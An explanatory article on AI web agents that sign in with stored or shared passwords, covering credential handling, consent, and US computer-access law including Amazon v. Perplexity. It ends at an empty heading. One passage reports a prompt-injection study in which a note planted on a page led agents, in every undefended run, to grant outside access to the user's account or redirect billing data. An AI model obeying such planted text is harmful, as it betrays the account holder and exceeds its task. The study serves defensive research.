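# AI agents that log into websites with stored or shared passwords: permission, security and misuse

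## What happens when an AI agent logs in with a stored password?

A web agent is an AI system that operates websites by itself. A person describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms until it has finished or cannot go further. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell these agents for jobs such as comparing prices, booking travel and dealing with paperwork. Much of that work requires logging in. In August 2026 OpenAI let the agent in ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks, use signed-in websites. The examples in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) include filling out passport renewal forms and checking the price of an X-ray through an insurance portal.

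An agent needs a credential to get past a login page. A credential is anything that proves to a website who is making the request, such as a password, an API key (a long code that a service issues to a program) or a session cookie (a small piece of data that the browser keeps after a login). Some people give their agent a credential list, which is a stored set of usernames and passwords for several accounts, and let it choose which one to use.

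A web agent runs in a loop, which Hossen (2026) describes in *The Agent Clicks Approve*. A surrounding program, called the framework, converts the current page into a form the model can read. The model replies with one or more actions, such as clicking or typing. The framework performs them in a browser, and the loop repeats with the resulting page. Hossen worked with an open-source framework named Browser Use. It gives the model each website as text representing the page's underlying structure, according to the *Browser Use* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT. The model chooses its next action based on its context, which contains the task, the page and the results of earlier steps. If the model itself is to type a password, the password must be in the context too.

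### What a correct password proves

Authentication means checking who is asking for access, while authorisation means deciding what the requester may do. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for authentication that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends. NIST's *Glossary* defines authentication as a process in which someone proves possession and control of something tied to a particular account. For a password, that something is a piece of knowledge.

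A correct password shows only that whoever entered it knows it. The website presumes that this is the account holder, but a spouse, an assistant, a thief or a piece of software could log in with the same password. According to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), logging in verifies control of an account, and an automated program can use valid credentials as well as a person can.

The website then lets the agent do everything the account is authorised to do, because an ordinary login has no way to limit a visitor to, for example, reading invoices but not placing orders. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) describes an experimental website where people set the limits for each of their agents and each agent proves its own identity. This required a specially designed site and a separate service to issue and check the agents' keys.

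Two further inventions make it safer to presume that whoever logs in is the account holder. A second factor is a proof of identity required in addition to the password. NIST sorts such proofs into something you know, something you have and something you are, and a code sent to a phone is evidence of having the phone. A passkey replaces the password. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) explains that the user's device holds a private cryptographic key for one website, often in secure hardware, and signs a challenge from that site to prove the key is there. The browser, rather than the user, determines which site is asking, so a counterfeit page cannot collect anything that works on the real one. Each use also requires a human gesture, such as touching a fingerprint reader, so an agent cannot use a passkey alone. There is also no string of characters to copy into a list. Agents that rely on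 stored passwords therefore work on sites where a password, or a password plus a code that someone can pass along, is still enough to log in.

### One login, step by step

A hypothetical research office of six people uses a web agent for routine errands. The office has given the agent a spreadsheet of 40 logins, with the website, username and password for each. Most are for journal subscriptions, but one opens a supplier portal with a saved payment card, another opens a former colleague's webmail, and a third came from a public page where strangers share passwords. Someone in the office asks the agent to collect four articles for a literature review.

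The agent follows a link to the first article and arrives at a login page. It must first judge from the page whether the task requires logging in at all, since a free copy might be one click away or the login box might be a trap. *LoginTrap* (2026) places this decision before the ones studied in research on password managers and autofill, which concern when and where to fill in a password.

Next the agent picks an entry. 1Password, a password manager that connects to Anthropic's Claude, suggests the login whose stored address matches the page, and if there are several it lets the user choose. If the passwords are in a plain spreadsheet, the model reads the rows and chooses one itself, which is easy for a journal with one row and harder for a publisher with three. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes a system that splits the work among several agents, one of which handles the logins.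 That agent's written instructions limit it to filling in form fields with stored credentials, and forbid it to generate its own credentials or share any with other agents.

The password can reach the login form by one of two routes. The direct route is through the model. *Log in with an AI agent*, a guide from Browserless, a company that provides browsers for automation, includes a sample request telling the agent to enter an email address and password and click the login button. The research office's use of this route is rather extreme, because if the agent opens the whole spreadsheet to find one journal, all 40 passwords enter the model's context when the task needs only one.

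Separate software, called a credential broker, can instead enter the password on the model's behalf. Browser Use lets a developer store logins by website and shows the model placeholders such as "x_pass", then substitutes the real values after the model has chosen its action. This hides the values only in text, and Browser Use warns that a screenshot can still show the model a value typed into a visible field. With 1Password, the user approves a request, the password manager fills the form, and Claude stops reading the page until the login has gone through. Google's password manager also signs its agent in without sharing the password, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. OpenAI keeps no list of logins for this purpose. Its agent pauses at the sign-in page, and the person types the username and password into a form that, according to OpenAI's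 *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, sends them straight to the remote browser, out of the model's view.

However the password reaches the website, the site checks it against its records, may ask for a second factor, and starts a session, the signed-in state that follows a login. NIST's *Session Management* describes how sessions work. The site generates a secret of at least 64 bits at login, and the browser sends it with later requests, usually in a cookie. Without a session, people would have to prove their identity again on every page, which would lead them to find workarounds. The session lasts until the user logs out or a time limit expires.

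Once the agent has logged in, the cookie matters more than the password. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*, a report on OpenAI's August release, points out that such a cookie is enough to enter an account without the password or second factor. OpenAI keeps the session on a computer in its own cloud for future tasks until it expires. Anthropic's agent can skip the login page. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* explains how a user can import cookies from an everyday browser, site by site, so that the agent starts out signed in. NIST wants websites to repeat authentication periodically in case the user has left the desk without logging out, but in the research office the user may not have been there when the session began.

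Finally, the agent acts, and it can do anything the account allows. Hossen notes that each request the agent sends carries the user's authentication, so the website treats the session as valid. Hossen gave agents harmless tasks, such as summarising a page, and planted a short note on the page suggesting an extra step. In all 73 runs without a defence, the agent carried out that step, either approving an outside program's access to the user's account or registering an outside address to receive the account's billing data. The test server accepted any request in the session without further confirmation, as would a site that requires only a login. A bank that requires a new code for each transfer would have been better protected.

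This means the office's agent, when it signs in to the supplier portal to look up a delivery date, can also order a centrifuge with the saved card. Some developers, including OpenAI and Google, design their agents to stop for confirmation before steps such as a payment. The portal doesn't require that confirmation and would accept the order without it.

### Why people hand over their passwords

The simplest reason agents use stored passwords is that many websites offer no other way to log in. Ganesan observes that agents work with services designed for human users or conventional software, so they use whatever credentials those services already accept. OpenAI tells users to prefer a connected app, a link set up by the website and the agent's developer, when one can do the task. But such a connection doesn't always exist, and even purpose-built connections often rely on fixed secrets. Ganesan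 cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source connectors between AI models and outside services. Of these, 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth, the common standard for granting a program limited access without a password. A small journal publisher or a regional laboratory supplier is unlikely to offer a more secure option.

The other reason people give agents their passwords is to avoid interruptions. An agent is useful because it can work while its user does something else, and every login that needs a person reduces that benefit. Wang (2025), in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, writes that agents stall while the browser waits for someone to enter a password, and that users often give the agent their credentials directly to avoid this. Paul Klein, chief executive of the browser company Browserbase, said in IT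 Brew's *AI browsers are here, and so are attackers* that "people were giving agents a list of their passwords". Wang works for 1Password and Klein's company is its partner, so both were promoting a product that replaces the practice, and neither gave a figure for how common it is. The incentive is still real. OpenAI advertises that its cloud agent keeps working after the user has shut the computer, but also explains that it pauses for a sign-in. If the research office sets its agent to check 30 journals overnight and the agent needs a person at each new login, it will stop at the first one until morning.

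OpenAI tells users never to paste passwords into the conversation, and Anthropic prohibits Claude from entering sensitive data in the browser and directs users to 1Password for logins. These rules cover only each company's own products. Someone who builds an agent from an open-source framework can give it any file, including one that contains passwords.

### Who is involved, and whose passwords they are

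Four parties have a stake in such a login. The account holder is the person or organisation the website issued the account to. The operator runs the agent and sets its task. The developer builds the agent or the model inside it. The platform is the website or service that issued the account and runs the computers behind it. When someone sends an agent to their own electricity account, they are both account holder and operator, and the arrangement feels like using any other software. The research office is the operator for all of its agent's logins, but it may not be the account holder. A university library might hold the journal subscriptions, and it is unclear whether the departed colleague or the employer holds the webmail account.

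Google tells users they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including mistakes and unexpected purchases. OpenAI says of its cloud browser that each website ultimately decides whether to let it in. Neither statement settles who is responsible when the account belongs to someone else who has never heard of the agent.

What happens depends largely on where the password came from. In the simplest case, the login is the user's own. Chrome's settings, for instance, list the sites where the user has allowed Gemini to sign in, and the user can remove any of them.

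A team's password list contains logins that several people use, often for accounts where everyone shares one username and password. One member can therefore give an agent access that belongs to the whole team. Vendors partly recognise this by giving administrators some control. A business's administrator must switch on automatic filling by agents before staff can use 1Password with Claude, and the owner of a team plan can turn off cookie import in Anthropic's browser. If a team keeps its passwords in a spreadsheet, it has no administrator who can set such controls.

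Stored passwords may also come from lists of other people's logins, which the operator found in public or somebody stole. The best-known public collection was BugMeNot. Volunteers began filling it in 2003 with logins they had created for various websites, so that others could skip registration. Slashdot's *BugMeNot Calls It Quits* (2026), quoting the German news site heise online, reported its closure in November and noted that its logins had rarely worked recently because websites had found and blocked most of them. The volunteers shared their logins willingly, though without the websites' agreement, whereas leaked logins are exposed without their owners' consent. In the same month, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Zwei Milliarden Zugangsdaten offen im Netz* (2026) reported that nearly two billion customer logins, including those of Amazon, PayPal, Netflix and Google users, had been accessible unencrypted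 on the open internet.

The office's spreadsheet mixes these sources. It lists a researcher's personal journal login a few rows from the shared supplier account, and the ex-colleague's webmail and the login from the password-sharing page further down. Every row has the same three columns. Unless someone adds a fourth to record who agreed to what, the agent has only a username and a password, and it can't tell from a successful login whether anyone gave permission.

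## Whose consent does the agent need?

To fill in that missing fourth column, the research office would have to check three separate permissions. The account holder must agree to the agent using the login, and the platform must agree to admit an agent. Many accounts also contain information about other people, such as everyone who has written to a mailbox, and those people may never have agreed to a program reading it. One permission doesn't imply the others. A subscriber may let an agent log in to a journal that forbids automated visitors. Even where the journal allows agents, the subscriber may not know that one is using their login. Courts have begun to consider whether a user's consent can override a website's refusal, which is a different question from whether anyone consented at all.

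### What an account holder has to agree to

Much of the thinking about consent to agents comes from engineers who want to replace shared passwords. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that users give their agents a digital authorisation. The website could then check that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted what it is about to do, none of which a password can confirm. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) starts from economics and reaches similar requirements. It argues that authorisation should be explicit, specific to a task and revocable, and it treats the agent as the account holder's representative, not as a second owner.

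On this view, consent is valid when the right person gives it, that person knows an agent will act, the agreement covers specific actions for a set period, and the person can withdraw it.

An agent needs consent from someone who holds the permissions they are delegating. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, makes it a rule that nobody can delegate more permissions than they have. If a colleague's job allows them to look at orders but not place them, they can't authorise an agent to place one, even though the shared password would let the agent do so.

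It can be hard to tell whose consent an agent needs to use a shared account. Moh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding How People Share Passwords*, surveyed 300 people in the United States who shared at least one account. Participants named a single owner for 79% of the accounts they described in detail, usually because that person paid for the account or had created it. But the person who pays and the person who created the account can be different people. Song, You and Lee (2021), in *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!*, interviewed 31 people in South Korea who shared 13 streaming accounts. When they split the cost, one person held the account but everyone had a claim to it, and they disagreed about how far that claim went. The office's supplier account has the same problem because the employer pays for it, one employee presumably registered it, and six people use it.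 One solution is to require several approvals. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a form of delegation that is valid only if a set number of people agree, and another that limits how many times authority can pass from one agent to the next.

The account holder must know that an agent will act, because people decide whether to lend a login by imagining what the borrower will do with it. Someone who lends one to a colleague probably pictures a person who reads a few pages during working hours and would hesitate over an odd instruction on a web page. Hossen's agents obeyed the planted note in every undefended run. An agent may also work all night, and it may involve another company, because some developers keep the signed-in session on their own computers. The lender might still agree knowing this. Zhang and Xu say the account holder should know which agent is involved, what data it will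 see, how long its access lasts, and which actions need separate confirmation.

The agreement then has to cover particular actions. Zhang and Xu argue that permission to compare products shouldn't include permission to pay, and that permission to summarise messages shouldn't include sending them. South and colleagues accept that nobody wants to approve every click, and warn that people who see too many requests begin to approve them without reading. They suggest settling the ordinary cases in advance and asking only about rare or sensitive ones. For the research office, "download articles, but ask before spending money" would be a reasonable agreement as long as everyone understands it the same way, but South and colleagues point out that phrases like "private emails" mean different things in different contexts.

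How long permission lasts matters because circumstances change after people agree, and a spreadsheet of passwords sets no end date. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* describes an experimental website whose example settings give a highly trusted agent two hours of access and the least trusted one five minutes.

Of the conditions for consent, the ability to withdraw it is the hardest to meet with a shared password. Often the only way to cut off the agent is to change the password, which also locks out every colleague who uses it. Zhang and Xu say withdrawal should also stop tasks under way and trigger the deletion of data where deletion rules apply. However, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when one agent has passed work to another, the second may carry on as if the consent still stood, and companies further down the chain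 may already have stored the data.

Consent is more complicated when a team shares an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent designs, describes a system called VERA, in which a shared agent stays available as long as at least one independent authorisation remains valid. This rule is sensible for access to an agent that serves several people, but it would be a bad one for a personal account. If a researcher withdraws their own journal login, it doesn't matter that five colleagues want to keep using it.

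### Does having the password mean having permission?

People who use a shared login rarely go through these conditions. They are more likely to reason that whoever was given the password was given permission. Spelled out for an agent, the argument has four premises:

1. The account holder gave the operator the password.
2. Giving someone a password permits them to use the account.
3. That permission covers everything the account can do.
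4. It also covers using the account through an agent.

Even if every premise were true, the argument would establish only that the agent has the account holder's permission, not that the platform or the people whose data is in the account have consented.

The first premise is often false, because people pass passwords on. *‘It’s Problematic but I’m not Concerned’* (Wang, Faklaris and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 23 members of workgroups at a US university, 17 of whom shared accounts. In one group, a former graduate student had created a login for a site where researchers recruit people for small online tasks. She emailed the password to anyone who needed it, and anyone who knew it could pass it on. After a password has been passed on a few times, the person using it may never have dealt with the person who created the account.

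The second premise, that people who share a password mean the other person to have access, is mostly right. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) reports that in Kaye's 2011 study of 122 people, a third had shared their personal email password. Kaye found that people thought about it before they shared, so they presumably intended to give access. But an IT worker told Wang and colleagues that a great many people had volunteered their university logins out of trust. Those people presumably trusted the IT worker not to misuse the password, which is different from inviting someone to use the account whenever they like.

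The third premise is false. Another IT worker described someone who gave an assistant their account password to arrange appointments and turn away vendors. When a new PIN for online banking arrived in the same account, the assistant used it to take money, first in small amounts and then in large ones. This is a single case told second-hand, and stealing would be wrong whatever the password was for. But even reading the bank's messages out of curiosity would have gone beyond the tasks the password was shared for, although the password made it possible.

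The fourth premise matters most for agents. In the closest case from the same interviews, about 20 students gave their university passwords to their parents, who passed them to a small company that helped with financial aid. The university noticed when all the accounts received logins from the same place. The company was apparently trying to help the students, who might have agreed if asked, but nobody asked them, and they had no control over whom their parents told.

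When a person watches an agent and approves each step, it is fair to compare the agent to a browser, a tool people choose without asking permission. Courts may or may not accept that comparison. It becomes weaker as the agent chooses more of the steps itself and works unsupervised. Someone who borrows an account and uses an agent this way has arranged for the account to operate in their absence, and the permission they were given to use it doesn't obviously cover that.

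The argument may seem convincing because websites have to behave as if it were true. South and colleagues discuss "apparent authority", a doctrine in the law on human representatives that can make a person responsible for what their representative does if a reasonable outsider would think the representative had authority, even if the person never granted it. It exists so that outsiders don't have to investigate everyone they deal with. A website can therefore have good reason to treat whoever logs in as authorised. The research office is in a different position because it can find out where its passwords came from.

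### The custom of sharing

Households and offices routinely share logins without formal agreements, and hardly anyone objects. It would be strange to require a couple with one streaming account to meet four conditions. Custom can create permission without anyone stating it, and sharing is often a reasonable response to poor design. *Normal and Easy* (Song, Faklaris and colleagues, 2019) traces many of the difficulties of sharing accounts at work to systems that still assume one user per account.

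But the surveys show fairly clearly that the custom has limits. Moh and colleagues found that people typically shared an account with two others, mostly partners and family. Two-thirds of the 981 accounts were for streaming video or music, and only three were for email. This seems to conflict with Kaye's finding that a third of people had shared an email password, perhaps because the studies asked different questions. Moh and colleagues counted accounts that two or more people actually used, and someone can know a partner's email password without ever logging in.

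The lack of objections is also weaker evidence of consent than it seems. In Moh and colleagues' survey, 20 of the 300 people weren't sure how many others had access to at least one of their accounts, and nobody can object to a user they don't know about. Refusing can also be socially awkward. Weirich and Sasse, whose research *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* also covers, found that people take a refusal to share a password as a sign of distrust. If colleagues ask a junior researcher to add a login to the office spreadsheet, the researcher might do so mainly to avoid seeming difficult.

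All these people were sharing passwords with other people, not with agents. Customs about agents could still develop, and in some offices they probably have. If everyone in the research office has watched the agent fetch articles for months, a researcher who adds a journal login to its spreadsheet has agreed to that use, even without signing a form, but not to the agent changing the account's email address or cancelling the subscription.

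### Why the platform has a say

If a subscriber may download an article by hand, it isn't obvious why the publisher should object to an agent doing it. Zhang and Xu take this objection seriously, arguing that the account holder already has the right to perform the action, so the dispute is only about how it is performed. A platform may have good reasons to restrict automation, such as protecting its computers from overload or keeping its fraud detection working. It may also want to protect the advertising income it would lose if customers never saw its advertisements, and the same ban can serve both purposes.

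Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements in an economic model. If the platform can refuse any agent, users and developers invest too little in useful automation, because the platform can cut them off after they have invested. If users can bring any agent they like, developers invest too little in safety, because some of the harm falls on the platform and on other people. They prefer certification, under which a platform could not turn away an agent that meets published standards merely because it is automated. Their simulations use parameter values chosen for illustration, so they show how the trade-off works but don't measure its size on any real website. Regardless of the simulations, account holders can accept risks for themselves but not for the website's other users.

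A platform also can't consent to an agent's access if it doesn't know an agent is signing in. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent signs in to an online clinic with ordinary credentials. The clinic, which agreed to admit only the doctor, assumes a doctor is looking and provides the full patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it bases its diagnosis on part of the record, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it hasn't used everything. Most shopping sites can likewise agree only to admit the customer because, according to *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, they lack a standard way for customers to delegate purchases to an agent.

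### Other people's data

Other people write much of what is in a mailbox. Zhang and Xu contrast shopping, where an agent mainly affects the customer and the shop, with private messaging, where it handles conversations and contact lists that include people who have not delegated anything to it. Their example is the dispute between WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, and Doubao, an AI assistant. People messaging the agent's user may not know whether a person or a program is replying. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* raises but does not answer the question of whose consent should govern effects on such bystanders.

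Nobody could delegate email if every correspondent had to consent, and nobody requires that consent before a human secretary opens the post. A more workable test, based on contextual integrity, which South and colleagues use, is whether information moves in a way that fits the setting in which people shared it. That depends on who receives the information, what it is about and on what terms it was shared. A supplier who emails the office about a late delivery expects someone there to look up the order, and little changes if an agent does it. But a student who writes to a supervisor about an illness expects only the supervisor to read the message. If an agent opens it while searching for a delivery date, its contents enter the model's context and may pass to the developer's computers.

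In practice, other people's interests limit what the account holder can authorise, even when nobody asks those people directly. Zhang and Xu propose three limits that a password doesn't impose: restricting an agent to the data its task requires, limiting what it keeps or passes on, and setting stricter standards for handling messages than for comparing prices.

### Four rows of the spreadsheet

Four of the research office's logins show how the permissions combine. The table gives the position before the office has asked anyone anything.

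| Login | Account holder's permission | Platform's permission | People whose data is inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's personal journal login | Yes, if the researcher added it for the agent | Depends on the journal's terms | Hardly affected |
| Shared supplier account | Probably for checking deliveries, not for ordering | Unknown | Slightly affected |
| Former colleague's webmail | None on record | Unknown | No permission, and much at stake |
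| Login from a public page | Unknown | Probably missing | Unknown |

The journal login is the easiest to fix. If the researcher entered it in the spreadsheet knowing what the agent does, their consent covers downloading articles, and they can withdraw it by deleting the row and changing the password. But someone else in the office requested the four articles for the literature review. A personal subscription may cover only the subscriber's own reading, in which case the journal would have grounds to object even if a human colleague downloaded them.

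Whoever is responsible for the office's purchasing needs to decide what the agent may do with the supplier account. Six people use the account to check deliveries, so letting the agent check them too is a small step. Letting it order with the saved card is a much larger one, and only someone authorised to spend the money can permit that. The supplier issued the account to an organisation and presumably expects several people to use it, though it may not expect software to. The other people affected are mainly staff whose names and addresses appear on orders.

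The webmail login is the worst of the four. If it is the colleague's private account, only the colleague can authorise its use, and the office should delete the row. If the employer issued it, the employer may be able to authorise a narrow search, such as one for an unpaid invoice. Even then, the people who wrote to the colleague didn't expect an agent to read their messages. A working password proves very little about consent. An interviewee told Wang and colleagues that "nothing happens" to a shared password after someone leaves the team.

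A login published for anyone to use may have the account holder's consent but not the website's. Volunteers who shared logins on BugMeNot often meant to give the accounts away, and some registered them with disposable email addresses. The websites had not agreed to this, since they offered free access in exchange for registration. BugMeNot refused logins for paid websites and let some site owners have their sites blocked, but users found ways round these restrictions. After BugMeNot blocked wikipedia.org, they listed Wikipedia logins under wikipedia.com.

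Other public logins may lack even the volunteer's permission. Anyone can post a username and password, including someone who stole them, and a stolen login looks the same as a donated one. If a stolen login opens a real person's account, that person never agreed to its use, the platform issued the account to someone else, and the people whose messages are inside don't know about it. Once a login is published, consent is also almost impossible to withdraw. BugMeNot has closed and can no longer remove logins on request, and it could never have removed the copy in the office's spreadsheet.

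## Is it illegal for an agent to log in when the website forbids it?

In the United States, a person who sends an agent into their own account against the website's rules probably breaks a contract but probably doesn't commit a crime. The courts have not finally settled the criminal question, and the risk rises sharply when the account belongs to someone else. Most of the law on agents comes from one unfinished lawsuit, in which Amazon is trying to keep a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity out of Amazon customers' accounts.

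### What the CFAA forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against unauthorised access to computers. Congress wrote it in the 1980s to punish hacking and widened it in 1996. It now covers any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, including practically every commercial website. Its most relevant provision for agents punishes anyone who intentionally accesses such a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and so obtains information. The victim can also sue, but a private suit also requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

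Such cases usually depend on "access", meaning who entered the computer, and "authorization", meaning whether that person had permission to enter. Older cases about borrowed passwords were almost entirely about authorization, because nobody doubted who had logged in. With agents, access is also difficult to determine, because the person who entered might be the user who set the task or the company whose model determined every click.

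### Three cases from before agents

*United States v. Nosal* (2016) is the older case that most resembles an office with a shared password list. David Nosal left Korn/Ferry, an executive search firm, to start a competitor, and two colleagues joined him. Korn/Ferry cancelled their logins. Nosal's former assistant still worked there, and the two colleagues used the assistant's login to take information from the firm's database of executives. A jury convicted Nosal for his part in this, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the conviction two to one. The court reasoned that the firm had withdrawn its permission and the assistant could not restore it by sharing a password. The dissenting judge, Stephen Reinhardt, warned that this reasoning could turn ordinary people who share passwords into criminals. The majority answered that the case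 concerned former employees whose access the firm had expressly ended.

A week later the same court decided *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power ran a website that brought a person's social networks together in one place, and its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts. During a promotion, Power's software caused Facebook to send messages to those users' friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power switched to other addresses and carried on. The court thought the users' permission was arguably enough at first, but not after the letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the holding as allowing a platform to revoke an outsider's access even if users freely shared their credentials. The judges compared Facebook to a bank, which can throw out someone who arrives with a shotgun even if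 a customer has lent that person the key to a safe-deposit box. The court added that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

The Supreme Court then narrowed the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His job gave him access to the database, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court reversed his conviction, six to three. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using a permitted part for an improper purpose. The Court compared this to whether a gate is up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether a gate must be a technical barrier or could also be a written rule.

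It is hard to tell which of these decisions applies to a clause that bans AI agents. The platform can argue that the clause is like Facebook's letter, which barred a particular visitor. The customer can reply that the site already lets them into their account, so the clause restricts only how they use it. *Van Buren* partly supports that reply, but the footnote leaves the platform's argument open.

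### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet is Perplexity's web browser, which runs on the user's own computer. It has an optional agent that the courts call the Assistant. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), when the Assistant shops on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Only the browser communicates with Amazon, in the customer's signed-in account.

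Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not let Perplexity's AI products into its store. According to HaystackID, a company that sells services for handling legal evidence, Amazon's complaint mainly alleged that Comet logged in to accounts with the customer's permission but not Amazon's, put customer data at risk, and presented itself as Google Chrome in its user-agent string, a short line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Amazon said that an accurate string would have let it block the Assistant. Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025 and tried technical blocks. On 31 October it sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, and on 4 November it sued. Perplexity replied with a blog post titled "Bullying Is Not Innovation".

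Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant until the court can decide the case. To get one, a company must show that it will probably win, that without the order it will suffer harm that money can't repair, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour the order. Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. She found the question close but thought Amazon likely to succeed, because Amazon had not authorised the access, whatever its customers had permitted. The order barred Perplexity's agents from the accounts and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through them. It never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it the following week, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

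On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith, writing for a unanimous panel of three, began with the meaning of "access", which *Van Buren* had described as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers directly, because its servers never contacted Amazon's. The panel then considered whether Perplexity had entered through the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or an organisation, and the court wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer was using the tool, so the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

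According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the panel concluded that *Power Ventures* did not control the outcome because it read that decision as mainly about authorisation, with access assumed and hardly discussed. The panel also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 trial court decision about a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer, without accessing Meta's servers. The judges accepted that the Assistant does more than collect data passively, but in both cases the developer's servers had not contacted the platform's.

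The judges supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies in civil suits too, since the same words define the crime. They worried that if Perplexity had broken the law, its customers might be criminals for helping it.

Amazon also failed to meet the other requirements for an injunction. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the panel considered a worse shopping experience an abstract harm, for which customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use. The evidence on cybersecurity was limited, and Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the claimed risks. The court concluded that barring the Assistant would leave shoppers with less choice and hold back a new technology without good reason.

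The panel found no access by Perplexity, so it didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, and the argument about the user-agent string became irrelevant. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the panel also didn't decide whether Amazon had lost $5,000. No appeals court has therefore said that a customer's consent overrides Amazon's refusal. The Ninth Circuit said only that Amazon had probably sued the wrong party under this statute.

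### Is the agent the user's tool?

Perplexity argues that customers may use any software they like to operate their own accounts. It compared the Assistant to autofill, which enters a user's card number or address. In both cases, the software enters information the user could have typed themselves, and nobody considers Chrome's autofill unauthorized access by Google. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), Perplexity's opening brief warned that the injunction would let platforms use criminal law against competing products that their own users had chosen to install.

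The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that advises developers worried about the CFAA, supported Perplexity in court together with the browser maker Mozilla and others. The judges praised its brief for giving the clearest account of how the system works. EFF considers the ruling right both technically and legally, because users operate the browser, and says large companies too often use the statute to intimidate makers of helpful tools. Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who writes about web scraping, had called Judge Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort". In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, he complained that she never asked whether an agent is more like a browser or more like a human assistant given a task by the user. That criticism seems fair, because the customer's permission nearly settles the question if the agent is like a browser, but *Power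 Ventures* is much harder to avoid if it is like an assistant.

Amazon's best argument is that Perplexity takes part in every step. Autofill types an address it has stored, while Perplexity's servers look at the page and decide what to click. Amazon said the Assistant behaves like an efficient human shopper, with Perplexity directing it. The facts are very close to those of *Power Ventures*, apart from the route of the messages. There too, users had agreed, the platform had sent a letter, and the company had got round a block. It would be odd if a developer could avoid that ruling by relaying its instructions through the customer's laptop.

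Amazon also argues for disclosure. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app is a business dealing with another business, while Comet's user is already Amazon's customer. Still, Amazon can't choose whether to accept agents it doesn't recognise. It also has a commercial reason to want that choice, since customers who send an agent see less of its personalised shopping pages.

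In McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman comments on both sides of the argument. He raises the *Cablevision* case, in which a company stored television recordings on its own machines but the court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), by contrast, a company supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets and gave them some continuing help, and Ticketmaster won against the supplier on several legal theories. At some point, a supplier gives enough help to count as the one acting. Goldman criticizes the Perplexity ruling because nobody can tell where that point lies, which he says will lead to inconsistent decisions and expensive lawsuits.

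The August ruling relies heavily on where the browser runs. OpenAI's cloud browser contacts websites from OpenAI's computers, but a customer could give it and Comet the same task in the same account and notice little difference. The law firm Cooley warns that agents that don't use the customer's computer as a relay carry more risk under the CFAA. Under *Cablevision*'s reasoning, the customer might still be the one who acts, but the Ninth Circuit hasn't said so. Shumaker, another law firm, notes that the panel also declined to decide how much control over the Assistant would amount to entry by Perplexity.

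The ruling also leaves users exposed to the danger that worried the judges. Under the ruling, the customer is the person who accesses Amazon's computers, which is the first thing a prosecutor or platform would need to establish against that customer. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt, quoted by HaystackID, thinks platforms may now pursue users, as the record industry once sued its own customers. *Van Buren* and the rule of lenity would be strong defences for someone using their own account. Amazon also has an obvious reason not to sue its customers.

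### The case in December 2026

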